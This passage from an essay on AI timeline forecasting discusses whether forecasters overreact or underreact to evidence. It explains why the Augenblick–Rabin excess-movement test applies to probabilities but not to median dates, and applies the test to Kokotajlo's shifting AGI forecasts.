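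Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). Forecasts of AI may show both tendencies. Respondents in 2022 underreacted to milestones that AI had already met. Alexander thinks Metaculus users overreacted to GPT-3, because they later reversed most of the change in their forecast date for weakly general AI.

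The test does not work on median dates. We can tell whether a change in a probability is large because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a date has no such limits. A 20-year change is enormous for someone who was sure of the decade and small for someone whose forecast was spread over two centuries. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person. Movement in expected values should equal the reduction in variance, so a tester would need each forecaster's whole probability curve.

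Even a rational forecaster's median can also move in a predictable direction. In the constant-chance example, the median wait is ten years and the mean wait is about 14.4. Each year without the event moves both dates one year later. If the event happens, the mean date moves about 14.4 years earlier and the median date ten years earlier. With a chance of about 7% a year, these changes cancel out on average for the mean date, but the median date moves about 0.3 years later per year.

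AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 at the end of 2022. His median moved 43 years earlier in under five years, but that doesn't show that he changed his mind too much.

The first two dates were inferred from probabilities, which the test can use. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%, though the definitions differed slightly. The movement is 0.01 and the uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.24, so the excess movement is 0.04, which is tiny. If more forecasters published their probabilities for a fixed year and kept them up to date, researchers could pool them and run the test properly. The test can't be run on revisions like the one about coding agents, because Karpathy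 gave no probability before or after.
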